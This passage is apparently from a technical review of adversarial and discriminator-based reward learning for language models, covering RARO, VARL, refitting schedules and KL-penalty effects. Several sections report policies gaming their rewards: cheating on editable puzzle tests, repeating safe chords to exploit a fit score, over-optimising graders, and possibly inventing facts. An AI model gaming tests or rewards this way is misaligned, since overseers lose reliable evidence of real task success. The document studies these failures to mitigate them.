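*Escaping the Verifier* applies continuous updating to multi-step reasoning problems. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), replaces the numerical discriminator with a critic that writes out its reasoning. The critic reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model serves as both critic and policy, and GRPO trains it in both roles.

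In the mathematics experiments, the policy received a reward of 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 if the critic called a tie. The critic received 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so its best option was to call a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly was below 55%. The training data contained the expert's final answers but no expert reasoning.

| Task and policy size | Before training | SFT | RARO | RL with a checker |
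|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| General mathematics, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO had no access to the program that checked answers, but its mathematics results are not fully independent of answer checking. When the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic can detect the match and label the pair a tie, which is much like comparing the answer with a key. Poetry is a better test of learning from demonstrations alone. The expert poems came from a public collection, and GPT-5 judged the results.

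None of the experiments froze the critic. The closest evidence comes from removing the store of all past policy answers, which normally supplied half of the critic's training pairs. Without it, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic had forgotten. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung widely, and the critic eventually labelled everything a tie. Accuracy on general mathematics with the smaller model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Ma and colleagues' pool of past comparisons addresses the same problem.

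Even the complete RARO method oscillated on poetry. Each of its steps took 15% to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker, and on the number puzzles it also needed more steps to reach similar accuracy.

### Adding a discriminator to a checker

If a checker exists but misses some of what matters, the discriminator can cover part of the rest. *Right in the Right Way* introduces VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which multiplies the two signals, so the reward is $D$ if a response passes the check and 0 otherwise.

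Using $D$ instead of the logit as the second factor avoids rewarding the policy for failing the check. The ideal logit is negative on average over the policy's own responses unless the policy matches the expert, so with the logit, a policy could get a higher reward by failing the check and receiving 0. Because failed responses receive 0 whatever their $D$, the researchers trained the discriminator only on policy responses that passed.

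They tested VARL on three tasks:

- When a model fixed faulty programs, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those in human fixes. Training on the checker alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the program.
- When a model wrote stories, the share that a judge preferred to human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did marginally better but gave much less varied stories.
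- On the number puzzles with editable tests, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with a cheating rate of about 1%.

Training with the discriminator as the only reward kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy at fixing programs. The discriminator had learned what human fixes look like, but not whether they work.

The study has no frozen-discriminator run, but the puzzle results suggest why updating helped. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. About 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If 10% of the starting policy's passing answers cheat too, the ideal $D$ is 0.5 for both honest and cheating answers, and a discriminator frozen at that point would keep rewarding both equally, however common cheating became. If cheating rose to 90% of passing answers, a refitted discriminator would give a cheating answer $0.1/(0.1+0.9)=0.1$ and an honest one 0.9.

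### When to hold the discriminator still

Continuous updating can skip steps. VARL updates its discriminator only when the discriminator's accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong relative to the policy.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used a similar rule for a model that plays chords to a live melody. The main reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. They added a discriminator reward of $-\log(1-D)$ for chord sequences that resembled human ones. The rule had two phases:

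1. For the first 200 policy updates, update the discriminator after every fifth one.
2. After that, update it only if the discriminator reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. Otherwise, hold it fixed.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 0.63$, so the discriminator did not change until it classified the policy's chords as more likely human than not. It changed only 27 times over the remaining 800 policy updates. For about 97% of that phase, the policy trained against a temporarily frozen reward.

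The discriminator restored variety without making the harmony worse. A diversity score rose from 20.8 without it to 26.6 with it, close to the 27.9 of the human music, and the share of melody notes that fitted their chords rose slightly, from 47.6% to 49.7%. Twelve experienced musicians found that the model adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system. However, Wu and colleagues didn't compare their rule with updating at every step or with freezing after the warm-up, so the benefit may come from having a discriminator at all.

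Their rule is still a useful guide for anyone starting from a frozen reward. Developers can keep the discriminator fixed while the policy can still learn from it, and refit it only when the policy's outputs score as high as the demonstrations.

### Refitting in rounds

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied longer rounds. Their reward was a language model that graded each response, rather than a discriminator, and a stronger model stood in for the human expert. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned alignment research experiments. They measured success by how much of the gap between the starting policy and one trained directly on the expert's scores they recovered.

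In one version, they trained the policy against the grader until the expert's scores fell, collected new written feedback from the expert, and rewrote the grader's instructions. This recovered about 35% of the gap for stories, with little improvement after the first rewrite. The grader's agreement with the expert generally didn't return to its original level, and Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Going back to the last good checkpoint before refitting is therefore better than trying to repair a policy that has deteriorated.

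Fine-tuning the grader at fixed intervals worked much better. The story-writing policy recovered the whole gap with 20,000 initial expert grades and 10,000 more every 800 steps, and about 80% of it with 3,000 initial grades and 1,500 more every 500 steps. The research-planning policy recovered the whole gap with 3,000 initial grades and 1,500 more every 250 steps.

These graders learned from the expert's written reasoning. When the researchers trained one on numerical scores alone, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round, even though each refit restored the grader's agreement with the expert. A discriminator's labels contain even less information than numerical scores, which suggests that its rounds may need to be shorter than 200 steps. However, the comparison of graders comes from one task, with one or two training runs per method.

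*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both alternate reward and policy updates from demonstrations, but they use different reward objectives. The 2024 paper's explicit method, Reward-learning Fine-Tune, collects expert and policy responses, updates the reward $K$ times, then trains the policy on the updated reward. The paper's methods raised a model's average on a public set of benchmarks from 59.47% to 61.03%, a modest gain over SFT.

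### How refitting interacts with the KL penalty

A frozen log-density ratio makes the expert the exact target at $\beta = 1$ because the KL penalty corrects for the policy's movement away from the reference. A refitted discriminator already makes that correction, so keeping the penalty makes it twice. If the discriminator is perfect and always up to date, and the reward is the logit, the policy settles at

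$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p_E(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}},$$

which is a compromise between the expert and the reference policy. In the two-type example, the expert gives response A 80% of the time and the reference policy 20%. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A.

| β | Frozen reward | Refitted at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
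| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A frozen reward therefore needs a strong penalty to keep the policy from moving past the expert, while a continuously refitted reward needs a weak penalty so that the policy can reach the expert. GAD, RARO and the music model all used $\beta = 0.001$, and VARL used 0.001 or no penalty. Using these values with a frozen reward would leave little to stop the policy from overshooting the expert.

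Refitting in rounds can also make the policy oscillate. Suppose developers train to the optimum in each round, draw the next negative samples from the resulting policy, and make that policy the new reference. Each round then multiplies the difference in log-odds between expert and policy by $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ the difference halves, so A's share goes from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.74. At $\beta = 0.5$ the difference keeps its size but changes sign, so the policy alternates between 0.20 and 0.985. At smaller $\beta$, the swings grow. With the small penalties that developers use in practice, refitting in rounds can work only if each round ends well before the optimum.

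### What remains of the reward after training

Refitting may improve the policy but make the reward useless for training another one. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator gives every response $D = 0.5$, so in the two-type example the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.77 to zero. Training a new policy from the original model against this final discriminator would not improve it, although the first discriminator, fitted on the starting policy, could have improved it a lot.

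This is a property of the classification loss. The reward update in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* avoids it in the ideal case. The method looks for the reward whose best policy, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient of that log-probability with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\nabla r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla r(x,y)]\right).$$

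When the policy matches the expert, the two averages cancel and the reward stops changing. It then equals $\beta \log(p_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so it still varies between responses. A new policy trained on this reward from the same reference with the same $\beta$ would also match the expert. At $\beta = 1$, this is the function an ideal frozen discriminator learns from the reference policy's samples.

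Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a robotics method from 2017, is another way to keep a reusable score. It uses the policy's known probability $\pi$ in the discriminator, $D = e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi)$. The ideal $D$ is $p_E/(p_E + \pi)$, where $p_E$ is the expert's probability, so the ideal $f$ is $\log p_E$ whatever the current policy is. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, but $f$ still ranks responses by how likely the expert is to give them.

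A reward that isn't flat can still be wrong about responses that the final policy no longer produces. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, new policies trained on the adversarial rewards from AIRL did very badly. A reusable reward must be trained on samples from early policies as well as late ones, whatever loss it uses.

RARO's final critic was only partly flat. Late in training it called a tie on about 70% of pairs, but it could still choose between the policy's own answers. Using it to pick one of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the largest model's accuracy on general mathematics from 57.8% to 68.4%, but left the win rate on poetry at 25.0%. Presumably the critic could still work through a mathematics problem to find the better answer, but had no comparable way to judge a poem. The experiment used the critic with the policy it had trained beside, so it doesn't show that the critic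 could train a new policy.

### The classifier that the imitator can't fool

In the Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that if imitation succeeds in Abbeel and Ng's loop, some mixture of the learned policies is indistinguishable from the expert. If it fails, a single classifier can tell the imitator from the expert however the imitator behaves. This second case seems to support freezing the reward, since a reward based on that classifier would never need refitting.

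The result is easiest to see with a linear score. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's responses and $\mu_E$ those of the expert's, and let the score be $w \cdot \mu$ for some weights $w$. Mixing policies averages their features, so the achievable averages form a convex set. If $\mu_E$ lies outside that set, some $w$ satisfies

$$w \cdot \mu_E > w \cdot \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every achievable policy } \pi.$$

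If $\mu_E$ lies inside the set, no such $w$ exists, because under any weights some policy scores at least as well as the expert.

PARED's discriminator is linear in its 44 terms, so the argument applies to it directly. A small model may never match GPT-5.1's average helpfulness, in which case a score based on true helpfulness would always rank GPT-5.1 higher. But the small model can easily write longer answers than GPT-5.1, so a score that rises steadily with length isn't safe to optimise against.

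A reward fixed in advance gives only a limited guarantee. Its discriminator separates the expert from the starting policy but may not separate the expert from every policy that training could produce. Abbeel and Ng's method takes several rounds to find the right weights, and Christiano suggests that each round should weight all strategies so far equally. He also notes that a learner able to anticipate the imitator's responses could choose its classifier in advance. A preliminary training run is a crude way to do this.

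A classifier that can't be fooled can also be a bad reward. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learning agent can't. The agent can't fool the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human", but if trained on that rule it may score very few points while trying to reach stars, even if it could have matched the human's score. Something similar could happen if GPT-5.1's answers contain facts that a small policy model hasn't learned. The policy can't supply those facts, and training it to include them could teach it to invent some.

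Christiano's remedy is to change the demonstrations. The expert inspects the classifier, finds which feature it relies on, and achieves the same goal without that feature. A human player would stop collecting stars. With GPT-5.1, developers could ask for new answers that use only facts given in the prompt. The classifier would then be more likely to reward things the policy can learn, but the expert would also be easier to imitate, which makes it less likely that a classifier the policy can't fool exists. A fixed reward is hardest to fool when the policy is least able to imitate the expert, so a reward that was safe for one model may fail for a more capable one.

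### Choosing how often to refit

The best schedule for refitting the reward depends mostly on how much information the discriminator receives, how much the policy has to change, and whether anyone needs the reward after training.

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The score only selects among samples, or other people need to inspect or reuse it | Freeze |
| A few inspected features, a clear gap in quality, a short run | Freeze, with alarms |
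| The frozen reward helped, then stalled, and the judge still prefers the expert | Refit in rounds |
| Each new discriminator needs testing or approval before use | Refit in rounds |
| The discriminator reads whole responses and the run is long | Update continuously |
| The starting policy's AUC is already close to 0.5 | Update continuously, or stop at SFT |
| Refitting takes seconds and nobody needs the final reward | Update continuously |

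A reasonable rule is to end each round after 200 steps or when AUC falls to 0.5, whichever comes first. Developers then return to the checkpoint that the judge rated highest, make it the new reference policy, and refit the reward on an equal mixture of its samples and older ones. If two refits in a row bring no improvement, further refits are unlikely to help, and the features or demonstrations probably need changing.

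Continuous updating requires a warm-up for both the policy and the discriminator, a store of old samples, an independent judge, and a rule that stops the discriminator from improving much faster than the policy. Developers should also save the discriminator at regular intervals so that, if they later need a fixed reward, they can test the saved versions on new policies. An early version may well work better than the last one.
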